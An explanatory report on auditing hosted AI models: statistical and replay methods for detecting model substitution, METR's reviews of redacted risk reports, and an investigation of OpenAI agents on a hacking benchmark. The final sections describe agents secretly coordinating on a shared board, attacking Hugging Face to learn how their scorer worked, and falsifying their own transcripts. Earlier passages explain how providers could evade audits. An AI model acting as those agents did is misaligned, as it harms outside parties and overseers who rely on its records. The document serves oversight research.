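An auditor who has only the text can compare the provider's answers with those of the reference implementation. Most research on this concerns *model substitution*, in which a company sells access to one model and secretly serves another. The substitute may be a smaller model or a *quantized* version, which stores the weights with fewer bits and is cheaper to run. Researchers usually study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because they can run the genuine model themselves.

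Small changes to a model are hard to detect from its output text. In earlier work, classifiers trained to recognise models by their style were about 98% accurate at distinguishing different models and about 80% accurate at distinguishing larger and smaller models of the same series. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this on four models and their quantized versions. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, against 50% for guessing. When asked what they were, the models usually gave the correct family name and developer but not their size or whether they were quantized, and a hidden instruction could make them give a false name.

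*Model equality testing*, a method by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares many answers at once. It counts how many token positions two answers have in common and combines three averages:

(similarity of two provider answers) + (similarity of two reference answers) − 2 × (similarity of one answer from each).

Suppose two provider answers agree at 20 positions on average, two reference answers at 22, and a provider answer and a reference answer at 18. The result is 20 + 22 − (2 × 18) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be near zero. To test whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result of at least 6, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

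Cai and colleagues found that this test usually missed quantization in smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but a provider could defeat it by mixing answers from the quantized and genuine models. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

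Honest providers can also fail a test that requires outputs to match exactly. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries, using greedy decoding, to various services and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly. They found token probabilities more informative than text, but many services do not disclose them.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from real conversations so that the provider cannot easily spot the audit. For each question, the auditor gets one answer from the provider and 100 from the reference model. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its words tend to fall, and ranks the provider's answer among the 100. If 37 reference answers score lower, its rank is 0.37. When both models are the same, the ranks over many questions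 should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and if they cluster instead, the models differ.

With 100 questions, the test detected 4-bit versions of a Llama model 64% of the time on average, compared with 59% for a Mistral model and 39% for a Gemma model. These figures average over every level of mixing, from no substituted answers to all of them. The test detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral no more often than its 5% false alarm rate. It detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules much more often, at average rates of 86% to 90%. Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider that knows the method.

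A detected difference may be trivial. In an audit of commercial services, model equality testing flagged one Mistral service in every trial. The service had been leaving out the space at the start of its answers. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

These tests would be of limited use in checking the claim of 3 March. They compare how two sources answer on average, so they might show that most of the 1,000 transcripts came from another model, but they cannot show whether a particular transcript is genuine. Rewriting ten of the answers would barely change the result.

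### Replaying with the same random seed

Replay can test individual tokens if the auditor knows the seed. Token-DiFR, a method developed by Karvonen and colleagues, relies on how vLLM and many other serving programs choose tokens. These programs draw a random number for each possible token, multiply it by a setting called the *temperature*, and add the result to that token's logit. They then pick the token with the largest sum. With the same seed, the auditor can draw the same random numbers and work out which token the program should have picked.

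If *v* is the token the auditor would pick and *c* is the one the provider claims, the margin between them is

(ℓ_v + *T* × g_v) − (ℓ_c + *T* × g_c),

where ℓ is a token's logit, g is its random number and *T* is the temperature. With three possible tokens and a temperature of 1, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
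| Second | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The auditor picks the second token. If the provider also claims the second token, the margin is 0. If it claims the first, the margin is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, and if it claims the third, the margin is 2.5.

Without the seed, all three claims would be plausible, because the model would pick those tokens about 56%, 34% and 9% of the time. With the seed, only the second token is expected, and rounding errors can explain only a small margin. In the honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about 99.9% of tokens had a margin of 0.15 or less.

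The auditor feeds the recorded answer through the model in one pass and calculates the margin for every token. Each calculation starts from the provider's earlier tokens, so a mismatch at one token does not affect later calculations. The auditor then caps very large margins, averages all the margins, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and auditor. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the wrong setup looks more suspicious than an honest batch, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. For models quantized to 4 bits, AUC was above 0.999 within 300 tokens. An auditor who wants very few false alarms needs more text. On Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models tested, a version of AUC that allows at most 1% false alarms was 0.977 at 300 tokens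 and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

The seed also makes cheating harder. A provider running a quantized model can adjust the temperature until its answers look as likely, on average, as the genuine model's. This adjustment defeated a test that measured only average likelihood, but Token-DiFR still detected the cheating.

The results were weaker when the auditor's hardware or software differed from the provider's. For Qwen3-30B, an auditor using H200 GPUs matched 97% of the tokens from an honest provider with A100 GPUs, and 95% from one using different serving software. Leaving aside tokens that the auditor's settings would have excluded, the average margin with the different software was 0.06. This was slightly more than the 0.05 for a model quantized to 4 bits, so the researchers left that software out of their main set of honest runs. Even without it, the standard score could not reliably distinguish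 a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 with 10,000 tokens, whereas a few thousand were enough when the auditor's setup matched the provider's.

Someone therefore has to decide which differences to accept as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Two scored about as expected from the number formats they advertised, and the other three differed more from the reference. Two of those three used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that the provider's setup differs from the reference, but not that the provider is cheating.

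The test of the five companies used a temperature of 0, which requires no random numbers and therefore no seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only at that temperature. The researchers also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one. To replay a run that used it, the auditor would need a record of how the server chose each token.

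A provider that chooses its own seeds can also select which outputs to report. Suppose the model complies with each dangerous request half the time, and the provider tries up to ten seeds per request until it gets a refusal. The chance that none of the ten produces a refusal is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. The provider could therefore report around 999 refusals in 1,000 requests, and every transcript would replay perfectly. To prevent this, the auditor could supply the seeds before the run and require an answer for each one. The provider chose its own seeds on 3 March, so replay would not show whether it reported every output.

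### Fingerprints of the computation

Tokens reveal little about small changes to a model, because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token. The model's internal activations change even when the token does not. A provider can save a short *activation fingerprint* as it generates the text, and the auditor can compare this with a fingerprint from the reference.

Karvonen and colleagues propose Activation-DiFR alongside Token-DiFR. In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the auditor use the same random matrix to compress thousands of activation values into a fingerprint of a few numbers. The compression roughly preserves distances, so similar activations give similar fingerprints. The method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It does not need a shared sampling seed, but the provider has to modify its software to save the fingerprints.

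A matching fingerprint shows that the text is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. A model can also process text that a person wrote. The provider could write 1,000 refusals by hand, run the claimed model over them, and save genuine fingerprints. The auditor would repeat the calculation and find a match. Token-DiFR would probably detect this, because the model would not have picked many of those words with the recorded seeds. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when an application needs the highest confidence.

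They also argue that a provider trying to save money gains nothing by faking fingerprints, since it would still have to run the genuine model. This argument holds for a company that secretly sells a cheaper model, but not for the 3 March claim, because a provider that wants to look safe may be willing to pay for the extra computing.

Timing matters as well. If the auditor asks for a fingerprint after the user has received an answer, the provider can serve users with a cheap model and run the genuine one only for the auditor. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, prevents the provider from changing the evidence afterwards:

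1. The provider converts the activations at each token into a list of *features*, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes activations as combinations of a few active patterns.
2. It keeps the 32 strongest features for each token and builds a Merkle tree from them.
3. It sends the root with the answer, before it knows which tokens the auditor will check.
4. The auditor picks tokens at random, opens their features, and compares them with a library of what the genuine model normally produces.

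Liu tested the method against 17 ways of cheating, including substitutes trained to imitate the genuine model's features, on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The method rejected all 17, and the one closest to passing scored 2.78 times the threshold. An older method, which requests the evidence afterwards, missed all 11 of the cheats tried on both methods. Making the commitment added at most 2.1% to the computing time when the server handled 32 requests together.

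The commitment does not prove that the features came from the answer the user received. A provider could serve a substitute's answer and run the genuine model alongside it to produce the features. In Liu's setup, this took 97% as long as honest service, so a provider would save little money. Like the earlier economic argument, this offers little protection against a provider with a different motive. Liu did not test models with 70 billion parameters or more, or fully retrained substitutes.

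### Who could hold the reference copy?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and replay its outputs. For a closed model like the one in the 3 March case, outside auditors have no reference implementation to compare the answers with, and better statistics cannot solve this.

The provider has the weights and could replay its own records, which can help find mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. During that time, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. But the public would have to take the provider's word for the result of its replay.

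A government institute or an independent auditor could instead hold a copy of the weights and replay randomly chosen transcripts without telling the provider which ones. This would give outsiders the strongest check, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from. The provider could reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own premises and letting the auditor supervise the replay there, or by using a hardware enclave. A cryptographic proof could remove the need for a copy, though it would take much more computation.

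Whoever holds the copy must also check that it is the right one, because replay would succeed even if the provider had tested one version and released another. If the provider sent a hash of the weight file on 3 March, the auditor could confirm that the copy matches that file. After the release, the auditor could use the tests described above to compare the copy with the public service.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a trusted auditor access only once, before the service starts. The method uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show with an answer. The auditor assigns each model a secret list of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those tokens more often. Later, the auditor can count the listed tokens in a published summary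 and judge whether it fits the claimed model, without the weights or the provider's logs.

The method requires the provider's cooperation, and it tests only the summary, so a provider could write the summary with the claimed model and the answer with a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues define a model's identity by its family and size, so swapping in a version with different safety training would not count as a substitution. Because the auditor has to prepare the add-on in advance, they could not apply the method to transcripts from a run that had already taken place.

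### Replaying an agent's work

An AI agent's run is harder to replay because much of its input comes from outside the model. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. It reads some files, looks up an error message on the web, edits the code, runs the tests, and reports that they all passed. An auditor who gives the agent the same task three months later may find that the web page has changed, a software library has a new version, or the provider has retired the model. Even if nothing has changed, one different token can lead to a different command, and from then on the two runs have little in common. A failed attempt to repeat the run is therefore weak evidence that the record is false.

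Replaying the original model requires its weights, serving code and settings, including the instructions and tool descriptions the agent received. A provider that intends to allow later audits would have to archive all of these before retiring a version.

The auditor can use the recorded tool outputs so that changes in the outside world don't affect the replay. At each step, the auditor gives the model the recorded history up to that point and checks whether it produces the recorded next action. If the auditor has the seeds, Token-DiFR could score every token the model wrote and treat the tool outputs as part of the input. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on chat answers of up to 512 tokens, so how well it works on long agent runs is still unknown.

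This kind of replay tests whether the claimed model would have taken these actions given these inputs. It can expose a step that another model or a person wrote, but it does not test whether the inputs were real. Suppose three tests failed, but the provider changed the tool output to "all tests passed" and let the model continue from there. The model would report success, and the whole record would replay without a mismatch. Tan and colleagues found the same weakness in replaying logged database values.

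Some of their solution also applies here. An auditor who has the original files can work out the contents of any file the agent read by applying the agent's later edits. The auditor can also rerun the tests in a saved copy of the software environment, which would reveal the three failures. The auditor cannot recompute web pages, emails or replies from other people, so checking those takes a copy from someone other than the provider, such as the website's owner or the email's sender.

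The auditor can also make small changes to the recorded tool outputs. If a file contained a comment suggesting that the task was a test, the auditor could delete the comment and see whether the model still took the same next step. This gives some evidence about how the model would behave in other circumstances, but usually only for one step at a time. Once the model issues a command that isn't in the record, there is no recorded output to return, and the auditor has to run the tool or stop.

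## What can reviewers conclude from redacted reports and selected evidence?

Querying and replay produce new evidence about a model, but reviewers can also work from evidence the provider already has. In *partial disclosure*, the provider shows a reviewer some of its documents, data and answers, and the public sees less than the reviewer did. This can help with questions that no query would settle, such as how the provider trained the model. But the reviewer has to trust that the material is genuine, and the public has to trust the reviewer too.

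The value of a review based on redacted reports or selected evidence depends on who selects the evidence, who may redact it, and whether the reviewer may tell the public that something important is missing. METR had little say in these matters at first. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and that this work should not be called an audit. Later agreements have given METR more freedom but have not always let it publish more.

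### The pilot review of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's then-current models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report together with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

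METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic had chosen all of this material. To find out what else might matter, METR sent the company an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One assumption was that Anthropic had shared everything it knew of that was essential to judging the model's dangerous capabilities. A company that confirms this while withholding something essential has made a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent. METR also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees see the answers so that they could spot mistakes.

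The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This matters because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

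Other answers were harder to check. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. When METR announced the review, it said it had taken many claims on good faith and its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

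The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in place. They covered details of training, data filtering, differences between models, and internal research. METR assessed their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redactions affected its disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified and agreed that the risk was low.

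The public can read the argument and most of the evidence, and see where text is missing. It cannot read Anthropic's answers to the checklist or check the compute estimates, which help support the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

### What a report leaves out without redacting

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic redacted five passages, four as intellectual property and one for public safety. METR noted that one of the passages labelled intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. A reviewer without access to the full text could not have made these corrections.

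Other withheld evidence was in private correspondence. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR dropped or softened several criticisms because of answers that do not appear in the risk report. For example, Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and staff had done a basic check of those. Based on this and other information about the scan, METR downgraded its criticism from significant to minor.

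Anthropic also told METR that its experiments on how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about errors elsewhere in the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed in correspondence.

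METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Outsiders can check that part of the reasoning. Anthropic could veto the review, but METR's only change was to reword one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed.

Two months later METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the risk report, none of them believed it could.

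METR saw the survey questions, and their design weakened the result considerably. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR received only summaries of these follow-ups.

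METR wrote in its March review that all five then changed their answers to no. In May, it reported that one of them had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR found the error only after getting more detail about the follow-ups.

METR judged that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with that conclusion because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate research in any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

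This time Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions, but the risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a company has withheld, since readers can see where text was redacted but not what the company never included.

### The redaction summary statement

After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. METR now begins some reports with a *redaction summary statement*, in which it tells readers whether the removed information was important to its conclusions.

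METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has such a statement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. It needed the companies' approval to disclose unpublished facts, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

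METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down. Outsiders can check the evidence that came from tests of public models and from published documents, but not the tests of internal models or the companies' accounts of their own monitoring.

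According to the redaction summary statement, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. This gives readers some protection, because if a company removed the strongest evidence against a finding, METR would have to disclose that or make a false statement.

But METR decides what counts as important, which it describes as a subjective judgment. The companies removed some details that supported the report's main claims, and the report does not note these removals because METR did not consider the details important enough. A reader with a different question, such as which company monitored its agents best, might have wanted those details. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

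Nor does the statement cover evidence that METR never saw. A company that withholds a document from the start has nothing to redact.

The companies could also leave the pilot without public notice until they approved the use of their unpublished information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn. METR says it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

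### When most of the best evidence is missing

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, combined unusually wide access with heavy redaction. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evidence it saw included benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic considered relevant information too sensitive to share even with METR.

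METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

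METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. METR disclosed that most of its best evidence had been removed. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Outsiders can check part of the central estimate. Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 with an earlier model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks that explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. Outsiders cannot test those models, so they have to take the scores on trust.

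METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. The redaction statement was candid, but it gave readers no way to decide between the interpretations.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an August report that METR had read in both public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate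 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly described the central estimate, but many readers would have imagined a figure well below 2. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and that the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. METR could make the first judgment because it had both versions of the report, and the public learned of that judgment because METR was free to publish it.

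### Choosing at random from a fixed set

In all these reviews, METR saw what the companies offered or agreed to provide on request. If the provider in the 3 March case showed a reviewer 50 transcripts of its own choosing, and all 50 were refusals, the reviewer would learn only that the model refused at least 50 of the 1,000 requests. The provider could have found 50 refusals to show even if the model had complied with 900 of them.

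The result would be much stronger evidence if the provider had committed to all 1,000 transcripts on the day and the reviewer had then picked 50 at random. If 100 of the recorded refusals were false, the reviewer would have only about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of missing all of them.

Random selection also helps the reviewer deal with redactions. Suppose the reviewer picks 300 transcripts at random, and the provider shares 294 and withholds six as too dangerous to share. The provider may be right, but a transcript in which the model explained how to make a weapon is both dangerous to share and evidence against the claim. If the reviewer ignored the six, the provider could hide its worst failures by withholding them.

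Suppose a provider withholds six of 300 randomly sampled transcripts, and the other 294 show no faults. A cautious reviewer would count all six as faults. The highest fault rate the reviewer could not exclude at 95% confidence would then be about 4%, compared with 1% if all 300 had been available and clean. The provider can still withhold transcripts, but each refusal weakens the finding. It could lower the limit by showing the six transcripts to a specialist whom both sides trust, if the specialist cleared some or all of them.

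A provider could also hash each paragraph of a document separately before redacting anything, then publish the redacted version with the hashes of the hidden paragraphs. Anyone could then check that the visible text was unchanged. In October 2025, the public had to rely on METR's word alone that Anthropic had marked every redaction.

Random selection needs a complete list to choose from, and much of what METR reviewed, such as the reasons why research is speeding up, does not come as a list. But METR could have drawn its 2025 interviewees at random from a staff list instead of starting with volunteers, and it could have asked to read all 16 survey responses and the five follow-up conversations in full.

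### Are the reasons for redacting good enough?

Companies have reason to be careful about what they show reviewers, because it could leak. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A company could therefore reasonably ask a reviewer to read its most sensitive files on the company's own machines.

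Sam McCandlish's reason for withholding evidence from the public is that it might help other developers go faster. This is partly a safety concern, as ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that it would worsen the risks METR was worried about. His concern is a good argument for withholding details of methods, and METR accepted in 2025 that details of Anthropic's training would plausibly benefit competitors.

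Competitive secrecy is a less convincing reason to redact overall figures. A rival learns little about how to speed up its research from being told that the acceleration factor is 1.97 rather than just below 2. Yet according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some estimates may reveal more than they appear to, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

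Narrower redaction rights would help reviewers draw conclusions from a report. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes an October 2026 agreement, separate from the November assessment, that lets METR publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

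In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that a reviewer's opinion can replace published evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She thinks the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. The November assessment supports her concern, because even people with the full evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

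Where publishing the evidence really would be harmful, more people could still see it in private. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. A second group of reviewers could also read the same files and reach its own conclusions before seeing METR's. If the two groups agreed, the public would have more reason to trust the result, though both would still depend on what Anthropic had chosen to show them.

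## What can investigators establish on a developer's premises?

In the reviews described so far, companies mostly chose what METR read. A company can also let investigators into its offices to work with raw records. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what the investigators found and how much evidence they lacked.

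The attack grew out of an internal test. On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

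By then the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. Because they believed their transcripts would be checked, they had a reason to falsify them, and the investigators later relied on those transcripts.

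### The terms and the access

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. It sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but it invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until ten each night.

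OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and repairs.

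OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the main terms and add a statement summarizing the redactions. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

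By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data.

The investigators also could not query HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what HPIM had written but could not test how it would behave.

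### Measuring what was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts, then all 1.2 million entries late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities used in the attack.

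A search like this is good at finding attackers, but it cannot show what share of the agents attacked. It can also miss an agent that organised the others without accessing Hugging Face. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, the investigators measured the gap by *message tracing*. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of these. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. With so small a sample, three matches are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then traced 25% of a larger sample of about 300 messages concerning the attack. Allowing for matches the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts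 contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts: 1,074 from HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. It found them by searching the ExploitGym runs of 7–13 July for the name of the board's storage location, followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This search rule was better because it selected every agent that had interacted with the board, whether or not the agent had attacked anything.

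The investigators then traced another 100 random messages. METR's appendix gives these results:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
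| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. The four middle rows total seven messages, but METR's text gives six, so the table seems to count one message twice. The resets happened when an agent's software environment returned to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory of recent events. Both messages in the third row came from one agent, which noted in its reasoning that it could see messages it did not remember sending.

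Since 99 of the 100 sampled messages came from agents in the dataset, METR concluded that those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample is just large enough to support this, because one miss in 100 rules out a missing share above about 4.7% with 95% confidence. But the investigators found the exact action for only 93 messages, so METR estimated that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity.

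Auditors could use tracing wherever a run leaves two records. In the 3 March case, the provider's servers might have logged the computing time of every request. An auditor could pick 100 log entries at random and ask for the matching transcripts. Unlike sampling from the transcripts, this could expose an evaluation that the provider had left out of them.

Tracing works only if nobody has altered the board and the transcripts to match, and OpenAI held both. If it had deleted an agent's transcript along with all its messages, the sample would have shown no gap. Doing this without leaving evidence would have been hard, because other agents' transcripts would still show them reading and answering the deleted messages. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

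The method also misses communication outside the board. Some agents communicated elsewhere in the software store, through an outside service, or through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages in the store. The estimate was consistent with what METR had seen, but METR did not investigate it carefully.

The agents may have changed the board too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start by collecting the evidence most likely to disappear. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights that probably allowed them to edit or delete messages, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones. They had no transcripts of the later break-in that gave agents those rights.

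### Rebuilding the order of events

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, they would place step 120 at 10:10.

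The time estimates were tested by hiding one known time and predicting it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The known times tended to cluster, so these tests provide little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without one. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

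The recorded times are accurate enough to show that agents had been using the board for more than two days before the attack took off, but they are less useful for deciding which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified records before the agent whose method spread across the board, and METR says inaccurate times might explain this order.

### When agents falsify their own transcripts

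When an agent makes a *tool call*, by running a command or using another tool, the transcript records the command and the result. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents falsified. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the result as "SPOOFTEST". Agents later found a way to make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another.

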